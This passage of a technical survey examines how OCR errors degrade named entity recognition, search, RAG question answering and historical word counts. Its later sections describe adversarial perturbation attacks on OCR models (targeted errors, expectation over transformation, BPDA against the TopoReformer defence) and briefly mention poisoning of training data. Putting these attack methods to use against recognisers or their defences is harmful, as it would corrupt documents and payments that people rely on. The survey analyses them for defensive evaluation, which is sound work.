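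Clustering therefore raises the share of intact sentences from 13% to 74%, but the share of intact five-letter words only from 90% to 93%. In the bad lines, about 63% of five-letter words contain an error, so a fact that appears only there is probably lost. An experiment that spreads errors evenly will overstate the damage to tasks that need whole sentences and leave out nearly unreadable pages.

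Errors can also repeat, since an OCR engine that reads the "rn" in "Hornby" as "m" will probably do so wherever the name appears in the same typeface. If an engine misreads one word in ten, the chance that it misreads all five mentions of a name is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, when errors are independent, but one in ten when it makes the same mistake every time.

### Names

Named entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text and labels each by type. *Assessing and Minimizing the Impact of OCR Quality on Named Entity Recognition* (2020) describes searching by such names as one of the main ways people search digitised documents. The researchers ran leading recognition methods on several standard test collections to estimate how much OCR quality affects them. Rakshit and colleagues describe performance as deteriorating significantly when the OCR error rate rises.

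OCR errors in names are hard to correct because the right spelling is seldom clear from the surrounding words. In "Mr Hornby of Leeds", the title and the capital letter show that "Hornby" is a person's name. If OCR outputs "Mr Homby of Leeds", a program can still use these clues to label "Homby" as a person, but it can't tell from the phrase that the surname is wrong. If OCR loses the capital letter or joins the name to the word before it, the program may miss the name.

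The measured loss therefore depends on the scoring. If OCR misreads "Hornby" as "Homby" but the name is still labelled as a person, a test that checks only the labels counts this as a success, while a test that also compares the text counts it as a failure. The second test is closer to what an archive needs, since a reader who searches for "Hornby" will not find the document.

### Relations between scientific terms

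Identifying how two names or terms relate also depends on the words between them. *Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction* (Jiang, D'Souza and colleagues, 2023) tests programs that classify the relation between two marked terms in a research paper's abstract. For example, one term might be part of the other, or a method for solving it. Libraries could use these classifications to build a map of research topics.

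The researchers used two collections of 500 abstracts each, SemEval18 and SciERC, and a combination of the two, which had 6,210 labelled relations. The abstracts were digital from the start, so they had to add the OCR errors. They took these from a dictionary that pairs common uncorrected OCR errors with the correct words. The HathiTrust Research Center had compiled it from 178,381 volumes of English-language literature published between 1700 and 1922.

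In each abstract, the program replaced some of the words that appeared in the dictionary, each with one of its listed errors. Errors made up about 18% of the text in the low-noise version and about 49% in the high-noise version. If errors were independent and every word had five letters, these shares would correspond to CERs of about 4% and 13%.

Jiang and colleagues took SciBERT, a language model trained on 1.14 million scientific papers, and trained it further on clean abstracts to act as the classifier for this task. The table shows its F1 score, averaged over the relation types.

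| Test text | SemEval18 | SciERC | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.4 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| About 18% errors | 73.2 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| About 49% errors | 56.4 | 60.1 | 57.4 |

The lower error rate lowered scores by 4 to 7 points and the higher one by 19 to 23. (The paper gives the smaller SemEval18 loss as 5.26 points, but the scores differ by 6.26.) The higher error rate was 2.7 times the lower one, but the loss was 3.1 to 4.5 times as large. The loss would grow this way if the model uses correct words to make up for wrong ones, because fewer correct words are left at the higher rate. Training on noisy text reduced the losses.

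When the text contained many OCR errors, the classifier's performance fell most on comparisons, part-whole relations, and relations between a general term and a specific one. It fell less on "result" and on "usage", in which one thing serves as a tool or input for another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a close semantic link between these two types may compensate for some of the errors. A simpler explanation for "usage" is that it makes up half of the combined collection. The classifier already tended to mistake other relations for "usage" on clean text. If it defaults to the most common label when the evidence is unclear, it will often label "usage" correctly while mislabeling the other relations.

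The errors are only partly realistic. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that using a dictionary to replace words may not reproduce the error patterns in digitised collections. In one of their examples, "The system is based on a multi-component architecture" becomes "The syftcm in state on a multi-component d'architettura". The "f" in "syftcm" comes from books that used the long s, which looks much like an f and would not appear in a modern research paper. "D'architettura" is Italian for "of architecture", so it is probably not a misreading.

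The test also gave the classifier an advantage, because people had marked the terms in the clean text and the marks carried over to the damaged text. A complete system would first have to find the terms in the damaged text, and would miss some of them before classifying any relations.

### Search

A search engine that matches words cannot find a document by a word that OCR has misspelled. According to *Survey of post OCR approaches* (2025), Bazzo, Lorentz and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impact of OCR Errors in Information Retrieval* (2020) that OCR errors noticeably affect retrieval at a word error rate (WER) of 5%, regardless of text length.

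This threshold is low. If errors are independent and words have five letters, a CER of 1% produces a WER of about 5%. An archive's OCR could therefore be good by the usual standard and still make search results measurably worse.

The survey also cites earlier studies in which search worked well on long texts despite fairly high error rates but deteriorated sharply on short ones. The two findings are compatible if search performance starts to decline at a WER of 5% and text length affects how fast it declines. A long article about a railway strike will probably contain the word "strike" many times, and one correct copy is enough for a match, but a photo caption may contain it only once, so a single error can prevent the match.

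A document with OCR errors may appear lower in search results even when it still matches the query. Many search engines rank documents partly by how often the query words occur in them. If OCR misreads four of an article's six mentions of "strike", the article looks less relevant than one with three correctly read mentions.

### Answering questions from retrieved pages

The system that gave the wrong name for a Visigothic king used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from passages that a search has found. If the collection consists of scanned pages, an OCR error can keep the system from finding the right passage, and it can also corrupt the answer in a passage the system does find.

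*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces OHRBench, a test built to separate these effects. It contains 8,561 pages from textbooks, contracts, newspapers, manuals and other documents, and 8,498 questions that GPT-4o wrote from the correct text. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the page.

The retrieval test measured how much of the passage containing the answer appeared in the two chunks of text that the search returned. The generation test gave the language model the correct page and scored its answer with F1. The overall test ran both steps together. The table shows averages over two search methods and two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B.

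| Source of the text | Edit distance from correct text | Retrieval | Generation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | – | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.18 | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.28 | 55.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 |
| Marker | 0.28 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| GOT | 0.27 | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

Even the best OCR system reduced the overall score by 5 points, or 14%. Edit distance predicted the overall score poorly. GOT's text was slightly closer to the correct text than InternVL's, but GOT's overall score was 5 points lower.

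Misread words explain only part of these losses. MinerU and Marker could not extract the contents of charts, which were the subject of 9% of the questions but accounted for about a third of MinerU's overall loss. On questions about ordinary text, MinerU scored 41.4, only 3.6 points below the 45.0 for correct text. The vision-language models did better on charts but worse on questions that required joining a paragraph split across columns or pages. On these questions, the correct text scored 18.7, MinerU 17.8, Qwen2.5-VL 8.8 and InternVL 3.1.

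### Wrong words and untidy formatting

The comparison above mixes many kinds of error, so Zhang and colleagues also added two kinds separately. Semantic noise consists of recognition errors that change the content. Formatting noise changes only the markup, for example by adding bold or italic commands, putting extra spaces in formulas, or writing a table in a different format.

They produced the semantic noise by damaging page images and running three OCR systems on them at three levels of damage. One annotator applied distortions such as watermarks, background marks and thickened letters. They adjusted these until a second annotator, who did not know what had changed, could no longer tell the artificially damaged pages from naturally damaged ones. The resulting errors are more natural than those from a dictionary, because they cluster where the page is hard to read and differ between systems.

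The researchers measured both kinds of noise on one scale by counting the questions whose supporting passage had changed. They compared each passage with the OCR text using the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order. If this covered more than 95% of the passage, they counted the question as unaffected.

Severe semantic noise, which affected more than 60% of the questions, cut the scores of most search methods and language models by nearly half. Formatting noise did much less damage. It had little effect on questions about plain text, and on questions about tables, formulas and charts it lowered scores by at most 12.7% for search methods and 9.1% for language models.

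Zhang and colleagues tested search with BM25, which matches words, and with BGE-M3, which compares vectors that represent meaning. Both lost accuracy steadily as semantic noise increased, and the researchers conclude that BGE-M3's better language understanding does not protect it. But their retrieval score measures how much of the correct passage appears in the returned text, so it falls when OCR has misread part of the passage, even if the search found the right one. They adjusted the score for this when testing formatting noise but do not describe an adjustment for semantic noise. Part of the loss would therefore be the same for any search method, and the difference between BM25 and BGE-M3 may be larger than it looks.

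The 95% threshold also misses small errors that matter. A 200-character passage can contain nine wrong characters and still count as unaffected, even if one of them is the digit needed to answer the question.

### Why some tasks tolerate more errors

These studies used different measures, so their results cannot be put on one scale. Across them, however, tasks tolerate errors better when many parts of the text support the same result than when the result depends on one exact string.

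The table gives the probability that enough of the text survives, for five simple cases and four character error rates, assuming independent errors.

| What the task needs | 1% CER | 2% CER | 5% CER | 10% CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 11 of 20 five-letter topic words | >99.9% | >99.9% | 99.3% | 73% |
| At least one of five mentions of a ten-letter name | >99.9% | >99.9% | 99.0% | 88% |
| The only mention of a ten-letter name | 90% | 82% | 60% | 35% |
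| A 16-digit number | 85% | 72% | 44% | 19% |
| A complete 100-character sentence | 37% | 13% | 0.6% | <0.1% |

Topic classification is like the first row, because an article about football contains "goal", "match", "league" and many other words that point to the topic, so a few errors rarely change the label. Search in a long document is like the second row, and search in a caption is like the third. Extracting an account number is like the fourth, because the number often appears only once and every digit has to be right.

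Relation classification falls between these cases. The model can use the whole abstract as background, but the evidence for a relation may be a single short phrase, such as "is composed of". Part-of-speech labelling is scored word by word, so correct words elsewhere cannot make up for a wrong one.

A wrong letter is also easier to repair than a wrong digit. "Recogmtion" resembles only one common English word. If a recogniser gets one digit of a three-digit amount wrong and outputs "800", the original could be any of 26 amounts, and a reader can't tell from the number which one is right or that there is an error.

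The table overestimates how well repeated names survive if OCR misreads a name the same way each time, and underestimates how well sentences survive if errors cluster. Its general order should still hold on real pages. Van Strien, Beelen and colleagues (2020) also found, in *Assessing the impact of OCR quality on downstream NLP tasks*, that the harm from OCR errors was harder to repair in some tasks than in others.

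### Whether newer language models tolerate more noise

Larger language models cope better with damaged text, but the gain depends on the type of damage. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2 7B with the 72-billion-parameter version. When given passages with severe formatting noise, the larger model answered a share of questions correctly that was 9.4 percentage points higher, compared with only 3.5 points higher for severe semantic noise. A larger model can interpret text despite odd markup, but it cannot recover a figure that is no longer there. Both gains may partly reflect the larger model's greater ability to answer questions in general.

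Passages with OCR errors often still contained the answer. The smaller model answered questions about these passages correctly roughly half to two-thirds as often as it answered the others. They made up 61% to 66% of all questions and about half of its correct answers. The average answer was only 3.5 tokens long, so many errors must have fallen in parts of the passage that were not needed to answer the question.

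Replacing a weak model with a stronger one can also make OCR errors matter more when those errors keep the search from finding the right page. When formatting noise made retrieval worse, the 72B model's score fell, but the small models' overall scores hardly changed because they often failed to use the right passage even when they had it.

Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer models are far more capable. The results with ChatGPT in the previous section suggest that newer models tolerate more noise when the surrounding text makes the meaning clear. It seldom does so for an isolated amount or account number.

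### Random errors and chosen ones

Controlled experiments measure average damage, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the drop in a task's score when a set $S$ of characters is wrong. An experiment with $k$ random errors estimates the average of $\Delta(S)$ over sets of that size. An attacker who can choose $k$ errors looks for

$$\max_{|S| = k} \Delta(S),$$

and also chooses what each wrong character becomes.

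The average effect of random errors can be far smaller than the worst-case effect of the same number of errors. On a page of 2,000 characters with one three-digit amount, a single random error hits the amount with a probability of 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If an experiment added one error to each of 1,000 such pages, it would change the amount on only one or two of them, and the error rate would appear harmless. An attacker needs only one error, placed in the amount on the page they are targeting.

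The classification results show a similar gap. Song and Shmatikov changed 1–2% of the words in film reviews, and the classifier got every tested review wrong. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, errors in about 18% of the text lowered SciBERT's score by only 4 to 7 points. The tasks and models differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but which words are changed matters more than how many.

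The average is a useful lower bound on the damage if attackers can produce any error they want, but often they cannot. The best targeted attack on TrOCR succeeded on about a quarter of the images even with full access to the model, and attackers without access to a model had much less control over its output. Controlled experiments with random errors are more informative about attacks that only make a page hard to read, although the errors from such attacks will not be randomly distributed either.

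## Evidence from digitised collections and systems in use

Studies of digitised collections compare the text that an OCR system produced with a corrected version of the same pages. They measure real error rates and the effects of these errors on searches and research, whereas experiments with artificial errors can only measure the damage from errors that researchers choose to add. However, the corrected pages are not a random sample.

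### Error rates in real collections

In *Impact of OCR errors on the use of digital libraries* (2017), Chiron, Doucet and colleagues gathered 12 million characters of OCR text with corrected transcriptions, half in English and half in French. The documents came from nine sources and dated from 1654 to 2000. The three sets of newspapers and periodicals each had an error rate of 4%, and the four sets of books had rates of 1% to 3%. Old newspapers have complex layouts and unusual fonts, and OCR got up to 10% of the characters wrong on some documents.

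It is unclear whether the rates for the nine sources count characters or words. Weighted by size, they average 2.4%, which is close to the share of words with a wrong letter or digit (2.5%) but far above the number of such errors per character (about 0.4%). The rates may therefore be word error rates, or they may include errors in punctuation and spacing, which the other two figures leave out.

About 37,000 of the 52,000 errors in letters and digits replaced one character with another. The most common was "f" for "s", because older books used the long s.

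These rates probably make the collections look better than they are, because Chiron and colleagues left out passages that were too garbled to match character by character with their transcriptions. Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, combined this collection with a later one and calculated average CERs of 6.4% for French, 7.5% for English, 24.0% for German and 28.6% for Dutch. They averaged over documents, so a short, badly read page counted as much as a long, clean book. The German figure covers only the 17% of documents whose two versions lined up.

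For most archives, nobody has an unbiased estimate of OCR accuracy. According to *Historic Newspaper OCR Accuracy*, a draft chapter of an online book, the true accuracy of OCR on nineteenth-century newspapers is unknown because measuring it would take large sets of accurate transcriptions.

### The same articles before and after correction

The most detailed comparison across tasks uses Australian newspapers. The National Library of Australia lets visitors to its Trove website correct the OCR text of old articles and keeps the uncorrected version. Van Strien and colleagues used 30,509 articles, many of them from Trove, and ran standard language software on the corrected and uncorrected versions of each.

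They sorted the articles into four bands by how closely the OCR text matched the corrected text. The best band, with similarity above 90%, held 38% of the articles, and the worst, with similarity of 70% or less, held 5%. The table compares these two bands. For each task, the result on the corrected text counts as the right answer, so a score of 1 or 100% would mean that OCR errors did not change the result. The search figures are derived from a ratio that van Strien and colleagues report.

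| Task and measure | Best band | Worst band |
|---|---|---|
| Names of people (F1) | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Names of countries, cities and similar places (F1) | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Grammatical links between neighbouring words (accuracy) | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Grammatical links between words more than five apart (accuracy) | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Number of articles a search finds, relative to corrected text | 85% | 43% |
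| Articles that stay in the matching topic | 42% | 20% |

OCR errors hurt the parsing of long grammatical links most. A parser has to interpret much of the text between a verb and a subject ten words earlier to connect them, and each error in that text can lead to a wrong connection. Sentence splitting also worked surprisingly badly, even on mostly correct articles, because a single wrong character could cut a sentence in two.

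The scores for names and grammar probably understate the damage, because the most badly garbled words dropped out of the test. Van Strien and colleagues could compare only words they had matched between the two versions, which were 78% of the words in the best band and 30% in the worst.

For the search test, the researchers entered 2,949 common nouns and, separately, 2,231 Australian place names. For the nouns, the first 25 results from the OCR text included on average 63% of the first 25 from the corrected text. The missing results were not necessarily more relevant than their replacements, but a historian would have read different articles. Searches also returned articles that did not contain the word. By the researchers' count, these false matches rose from 1.1% of results in the best band to 4.6% in the worst. The real figures may be higher, because a false match could cancel out a missed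 article in the same query.

The topic results are harder to interpret. Van Strien and colleagues trained one topic model on the OCR text and another on the corrected text, paired the most similar topics, and checked whether each article landed in the same pair. Topic models start from random values, so two models trained on identical text would also disagree somewhat, but the researchers report no such comparison. The worst band also had only about an eighth as many articles as the best, which would make its topics less stable. They observed that the topics from poor OCR text still looked sensible. A researcher who saw only those topics would have no reason to suspect that clean text would produce different ones. Van Strien and colleagues recommend topic modelling only for text that is at least 80% correct, and preferably above 90%.

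KB Lab, part of the Dutch national library, reports that OCR errors in Dutch collections did not generally compromise topic modelling or document classification, and that results on OCR text were sometimes better. This is compatible with the earlier, less optimistic finding, since a topic model can differ from the one clean text would give and still be useful for sorting documents.

Comparing two versions of the same article keeps its language and layout constant, which is a major strength of this design. The comparison between bands does not keep them constant. Badly read articles may also be older or have longer sentences, and language software trained on modern text may make more errors on them. The choice of articles is also a problem, because one of the datasets includes only those in which volunteers had corrected at least 85% of the lines. Volunteers choose what to correct, and they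 may prefer family notices or famous events and avoid pages they can hardly read.

### What people search for

Search logs show which OCR errors matter to the people who use an archive. Gallica, the digital library of the National Library of France, receives about 80 million queries a year. Chiron and colleagues collected its queries from December 2015 to March 2016 and removed 49 million that appeared to come from robots, which left 28 million. Of the 500 most common queries, 400 included a name. OCR also handles names poorly, because many are missing from the dictionaries that correction software uses.

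The researchers then looked up 26,000 search terms in their corrected collection. The terms occurred about 300,000 times, and OCR had misread about 8,000 of these occurrences, or 2.7%. The errors affected some 2,000 different terms, so Chiron and colleagues conclude that searches for 7% of the terms could miss documents. Later papers sometimes misquote this as 7% of relevant documents being missed, but the real share is unknown.

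The averages combine very different error rates for individual words. OCR misread the French words "quelques" and "toujours" less than 1% of the time, but "Connell" 31% of the time and "Fellowes" 66%. Such high rates for rare names may come from a single book in which OCR repeated the same mistake.

Chiron and colleagues propose a score to predict which terms are at risk:

$$\text{risk}_t = \frac{1}{\log(r_t)\cdot \text{len}(t)^2}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\log(1+f_p)$$

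Here $r_t$ is the number of times the term $t$ occurs in the collection and $\text{len}(t)$ is its length. The sum runs over the $n$ known error patterns that could affect the term, such as "h" read as "b", and $f_p$ is how often each pattern occurs. A rare name full of easily confused letters gets a high score. "Connell" and "Fellowes" scored above 0.15, while the two common French words scored below 0.05. The researchers checked the score against the same collection they had used to count the error patterns, so it may predict errors less well elsewhere.

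OCR can also create false matches. In nineteenth-century French newspapers on Gallica, it often misread "budget" as "gadget". Someone tracing the history of "gadget" would find false examples from decades before the word existed.

### Questions about historical pages

In *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models can answer questions from real OCR text. They built about 60,000 question-answer pairs from old books, newspapers and other documents in English, French and German. A language model wrote the questions from the corrected text. Six models released in 2024 then answered them, once from the corrected passage and once from the raw OCR text.

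The table shows how often responses from Qwen2.5 72B, one of these models, contained the expected answer. The last column gives the lowest and highest relative loss among all six models.

| Language | Mean CER | Mean WER | Corrected text | Raw OCR text | Relative loss | Loss, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.9% | 25.9% | 60.0% | 54.3% | 9.5% | 8–15% |
| French | 5.2% | 19.0% | 57.6% | 46.1% | 19.9% | 19–22% |
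| German | 28.2% | 87.1% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 60.4% | 59–66% |

French had the lowest error rates, yet its relative loss was twice that of English. One reason may be that the French answers were longer, averaging 3.1 words compared with 2.1 in English. A response counts as correct only if it contains the whole answer, and a longer answer has more places for an error.

The English loss is probably also too low. About 10,000 of the 10,875 English pairs come from American newspapers whose text GPT-3.5 had corrected, so the "correct" version may still contain errors. Piryani and colleagues separately tested 513 English questions with text that people had corrected. Gemma-2 27B scored 58.1% on the corrected text and 46.2% on the raw text, a relative loss of 20%, compared with only 7.5% on the full English set. The small set may have contained worse OCR, but the comparison suggests that the quality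 of the correction strongly affects the result.

The German results deserve little weight. Native speakers rated 100 pairs in each language from 1 to 5, and the German answers averaged 1.6 for correctness, compared with 3.8 for English and 3.3 for French. Even with the corrected passage, no model included the expected German answer in more than 18% of its responses. Much of the difficulty must come from the questions and the reference text.

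In one German example, OCR had turned "Bürgermeister" (mayor) into "Bürgermeistet". When asked who had read out a report, the model answered "Bürgermeistet Mousson", copying the misspelling. A reader would understand this answer, but it would not count as correct in the scoring.

### Counting words in old newspapers

Historians also use OCR text to count words and study which other words appear near them. In *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language*, Park and Cordell (2025) compared how seven American newspapers used "slave" and "servant" between 1850 and 1865. Both words referred to enslaved Black Americans, but "servant" was often a euphemism.

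If OCR reads "slave" as "slove", a person can guess the original, but a program that counts words will treat "slove" as a separate word and undercount "slave". This does little harm if OCR misreads the word at the same rate in every newspaper. But if a Northern and a Southern paper each print it 1,000 times, and OCR misreads it 5% of the time in the first and 20% in the second, the counts will be 950 and 800, and the Southern paper will seem to use the word 16% less often.

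Park and Cordell dealt with this by searching for the misspellings. They used FastText, a program that represents each word partly by the short strings of letters within it, so a misspelled word usually has a representation close to that of the correct word. FastText listed the words most similar to "slave" and "servant", and two people independently decided which were OCR errors.

The decisions were difficult. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two annotators reached 0.73 for "slave" but only 0.39 for "servant". They then agreed on stricter rules, accepting strings such as "slaveto", in which OCR had lost a space, but rejecting fragments such as "sla", which could also come from "slate" or "slam". These rules avoid false matches but miss some real ones.

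The search added 14,241 snippets for "slave" and 5,765 for "servant". Park and Cordell also had to remove reprinted text, because an advertisement that ran for months would otherwise dominate the results. OCR errors made this difficult too. OCR read the same word as "furnish" in one printing of an advertisement for the sale of an enslaved person and as "famish" in another. The researchers therefore looked for several shared sequences of five words instead of an exact match.

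They found that "slave" appeared near legal and economic words in both Southern and Northern papers, while "servant" appeared near domestic words in Southern papers and religious words in Northern ones. A difference this broad is unlikely to result from a few misread letters. A small change in a word's frequency is much easier to confuse with a change in OCR quality, which is why van Strien and colleagues warn against counting search results over time.

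### OCR errors in the training data of language models

Developers also train language models on digitised books and newspapers, which already contain many ordinary OCR errors. Song and Shmatikov's poisoning experiment, by contrast, concerned errors that an attacker planted in training data.

Todorov and Colavizza measured how these errors change what a model learns. They trained pairs of models from scratch in Dutch, English, French and German, with one model in each pair trained on OCR text and the other on the corrected version. Each model represents words as vectors, and words with related uses have similar vectors. They listed each word's nearest neighbours in both models and calculated the overlap. If five of a word's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both, the overlap is 0.5.

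The models diverged more as OCR quality fell. Simple methods based on which words occur together were less affected than the transformers BERT and ALBERT. However, the collections were tiny for language modelling, with between 0.7 million and 16 million characters, while BERT has 108 million parameters. Two BERT models trained on so little text might differ even if the text were identical. The result is a warning for historians who train a model on a small archive, but it provides little evidence about large models trained on trillions of words.

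Those large models need too much text for anyone to check by hand. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of about two trillion tokens for training language models. Digitised books, newspapers and other cultural material make up 44% of it. Most of these documents have no corrected version, so the researchers built two programs that estimate OCR quality from the text alone.

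The faster program, OCRoscope, relies on software that identifies the language of a text. Such software can recognise a long French text as French despite many errors, but often fails on a short, garbled piece. OCRoscope identifies the language of the whole document and then of every sequence of seven words. The document's quality score is the share of sequences identified as being in the same language as the whole.

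Langlais and colleagues give the example of a French newspaper from January 1793. The software could not assign 41% of the sequences, including "n k M p v riote Thorild", to any language, which gave the document a score of 59%. The French library's estimate was 85%, but that was for the share of valid words. If 85% of words are right and the errors are independent, only $0.85^7$, or 32%, of seven-word sequences contain no error, so the lower score is compatible with the library's estimate.

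The second program, OCRerrcr, is a language model with 400 million parameters that marks individual words as likely errors. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 documents in which people had labelled the mistakes. In one sentence it marked "cer", "irom" and "tho", which were misreadings of "her", "from" and "the". It is more accurate than OCRoscope but too slow to run easily on a very large collection.

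Both programs detect text that seems wrong, so they work best on non-words. OCRoscope would give a French text the same score if every date in it were wrong, as long as the words were French. It may also give a clean text a lower score because it quotes Latin. These tools can help developers decide which documents to repair or leave out, but a high score does not show that the text matches the page.

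Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that errors remain in the collection and suggest that these might even help models cope with typing mistakes. The two small models they trained on the collection performed about as well as others of their size on most tests. This shows that the collection is usable, but measuring any harm from the OCR errors would require a second model trained on a clean version of the same text.

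### Attacks in practice

None of the errors in these collections were deliberate. The best-known attack on OCR outside research is image spam. In the mid-2000s, email filters judged a message largely by its words, so spammers put the words into a picture. Filter developers responded by running OCR on the pictures. Spammers then tilted the letters, added speckles and coloured lines, and varied these details between copies so that a filter could not identify a picture by matching it to an earlier copy.

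Spammers could get past a filter's OCR without access to its model or a calculated perturbation. The distortion could be visible, because the recipient only had to be able to read the advertisement. Any wrong output was enough, and if a filter caught most of the copies, sending more cost almost nothing. Websites used the same weakness of OCR to protect themselves, asking visitors to type distorted letters from a picture to prove that they were human.

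Researchers have tested commercial products, including Baidu's OCR service and the cheque software that Balkanski and colleagues licensed, with images faintly altered to produce a chosen text. Some of these systems misread the images, but the experiments are not evidence that criminals use them.

A lack of reports of such attacks would be weak evidence that none had happened. A company that finds a wrong amount in its records will probably blame an ordinary OCR error, since an attack often produces output that looks the same. It may have kept only the text, or a compressed copy of the image in which little of the perturbation survives. If it discovers fraud, it may prefer not to publish the details, or may record the case as a false invoice without examining the pixels.

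A simple calculation shows how much the chance of detection matters. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% probability that such attacks occur. If attacks would lead to a public report only 10% of the time, the absence of reports should lower that probability to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 18\%.$$

If attacks would lead to a report 90% of the time, the same silence would lower it to about 2%.

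There are also good reasons to think such attacks are rare. A fraudster can send an invoice with a false amount printed on it, or change the bank details in an email, without knowing anything about neural networks. A hidden perturbation helps mainly where a person approves the image and a program acts on the text, as when a manager signs off an invoice and software makes the payment. An organisation with such a process could look for attacks by keeping the original images, having people reread a random sample, and examining the pixels wherever the stored text differs from the page.

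## Tests of defences

A defence against adversarial images can change the image before recognition, make the recogniser harder to fool, check the output text, or prepare the program that uses the text for errors. Several stop attacks that researchers designed without considering those defences. No published test seems to show a defence that keeps OCR reliable on whole pages when the attacker knows how the defence works.

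### Simple changes to the image

Changing an image's pixel values before recognition can weaken a faint perturbation. Several attack experiments showed this by accident or in side tests. OCRopus resisted Song and Shmatikov's images because it converted them to black and white, and JPEG compression and smaller page sizes also stopped many attacks.

Resizing shows why such steps work and how an attacker can get around them. Suppose a program halves the width and height of an image by averaging each block of four pixels. If an attack randomly raises or lowers each pixel by 8 brightness levels, the changes partly cancel out and their typical size falls to 4. But an attacker who shifts all four pixels in a block by 8 levels in the same direction still changes the average by the full 8.

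An attacker who doesn't know the exact step can prepare for many at once, using a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker minimises the average loss over a set of possible changes $T$, such as different sizes or levels of compression:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(f(T(x')), t')\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

Song and Shmatikov used this idea, with several scalings, for their printed word. The noise on the word was plainly visible, which suggests that rescanning a page at least makes an attack easier to see. An attacker can respond to conversion to black and white by flipping whole pixels, as Balkanski and colleagues did.

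These steps can also damage ordinary text. A threshold that turns grey noise white also whitens faint typewriter strokes. On an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, 10-point type is about 42 pixels high. Shrinking the page to 1,280 pixels on its longer side, as Han and colleagues did, reduces the type to about 15 pixels and a letter such as "e" to seven or eight.

### Rebuilding the image with a neural network

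A learned purifier reconstructs the image instead of applying a fixed change. *TopoReformer*, by Kumar and colleagues, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. The researchers trained it only on unaltered images, so it should learn to reproduce characters but not adversarial noise.

An ordinary autoencoder learns to make the rebuilt image match the original. TopoReformer adds a loss based on topology, the study of properties such as connectedness that survive stretching and bending. For a batch of images, let $A_X$ hold the distances between all pairs of images and $A_Z$ the distances between their compressed versions. The training loss is

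$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert A_X^{\pi_X} - A_Z^{\pi_X}\rVert^2 + \lVert A_Z^{\pi_Z} - A_X^{\pi_Z}\rVert^2\right),$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the topological part. The superscripts $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Z$ pick out the distances that determine how the images, or their compressed versions, connect into groups. To find them, imagine linking all images that are closer together than some limit, then slowly raising the limit. The distances at which separate groups join are among those that count.

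Kumar and colleagues motivate the method with the strokes and loops of letters, but this loss compares distances between whole images. It encourages the network to preserve how images cluster, and does not directly measure whether an "o" still has a hole.

A second network, the Reformer, then adjusts the rebuilt image to suit the classifier. An auxiliary module also gives the Reformer the compressed image. The researchers tested the complete defence on single handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and single letters (EMNIST). The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, under the stronger version of each standard attack.

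| Attack | Digits, no defence | Digits, defence | Letters, no defence | Letters, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.3 | 75.2 | 33.9 | 68.8 |
| PGD | 96.6 | 97.6 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| FGSM | 96.6 | 97.5 | 72.6 | 84.4 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps and returns the image to the permitted range after each one. On digits, PGD and FGSM did almost no harm even without the defence, so those results are little evidence that it works. Both could change each pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Against PGD on letters, the autoencoder and Reformer scored 89.5% without the auxiliary module, almost 6 points more than the complete defence.

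The adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, are a better test. Kumar and colleagues used EOT and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a method for attacking defences that block or distort the gradient. BPDA runs the image through the real defence but substitutes a simpler function for the defence when computing the gradient. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

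| Attack | Digits, no defence | Digits, defence | Letters, no defence | Letters, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 99.1 | 9.2 | 97.7 | 28.3 |
| EOT and BPDA together | 99.7 | 36.6 | 98.7 | 44.3 |
| BPDA alone | 99.6 | 81.1 | 95.3 | 84.5 |

The defence stopped fewer than one in five attacks that used BPDA alone, and an attacker is free to choose that method. The table suggests that the defence does no more than hide the gradient, although Kumar and colleagues take its good result against EOT as a sign that it does. If the EOT attack used the defence's own gradient, then BPDA's rough substitute worked far better than that gradient, which is a common sign of a hidden gradient.

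The last test used the watermark attack by Chen and colleagues on five recognisers that read single words.

| Recogniser | Attacker's text, no defence | Attacker's text, defence | Correct characters, no defence | Correct characters, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100% | 78.8% | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| Rosetta | 99.8% | 44.1% | 69.7% | 86.0% |
| STAR-Net | 98.9% | 65.2% | 74.5% | 79.8% |
| RARE | 99.9% | 87.7% | 51.3% | 65.2% |
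| TRBA | 99.8% | 60.8% | 46.7% | 80.3% |

The defence reduced the attacker's control over the output, but many words must still have been wrong. The best result was 86% correct characters, at which 47% of five-letter words would be fully correct if errors were independent. Kumar and colleagues do not describe an adaptive version of the watermark attack.

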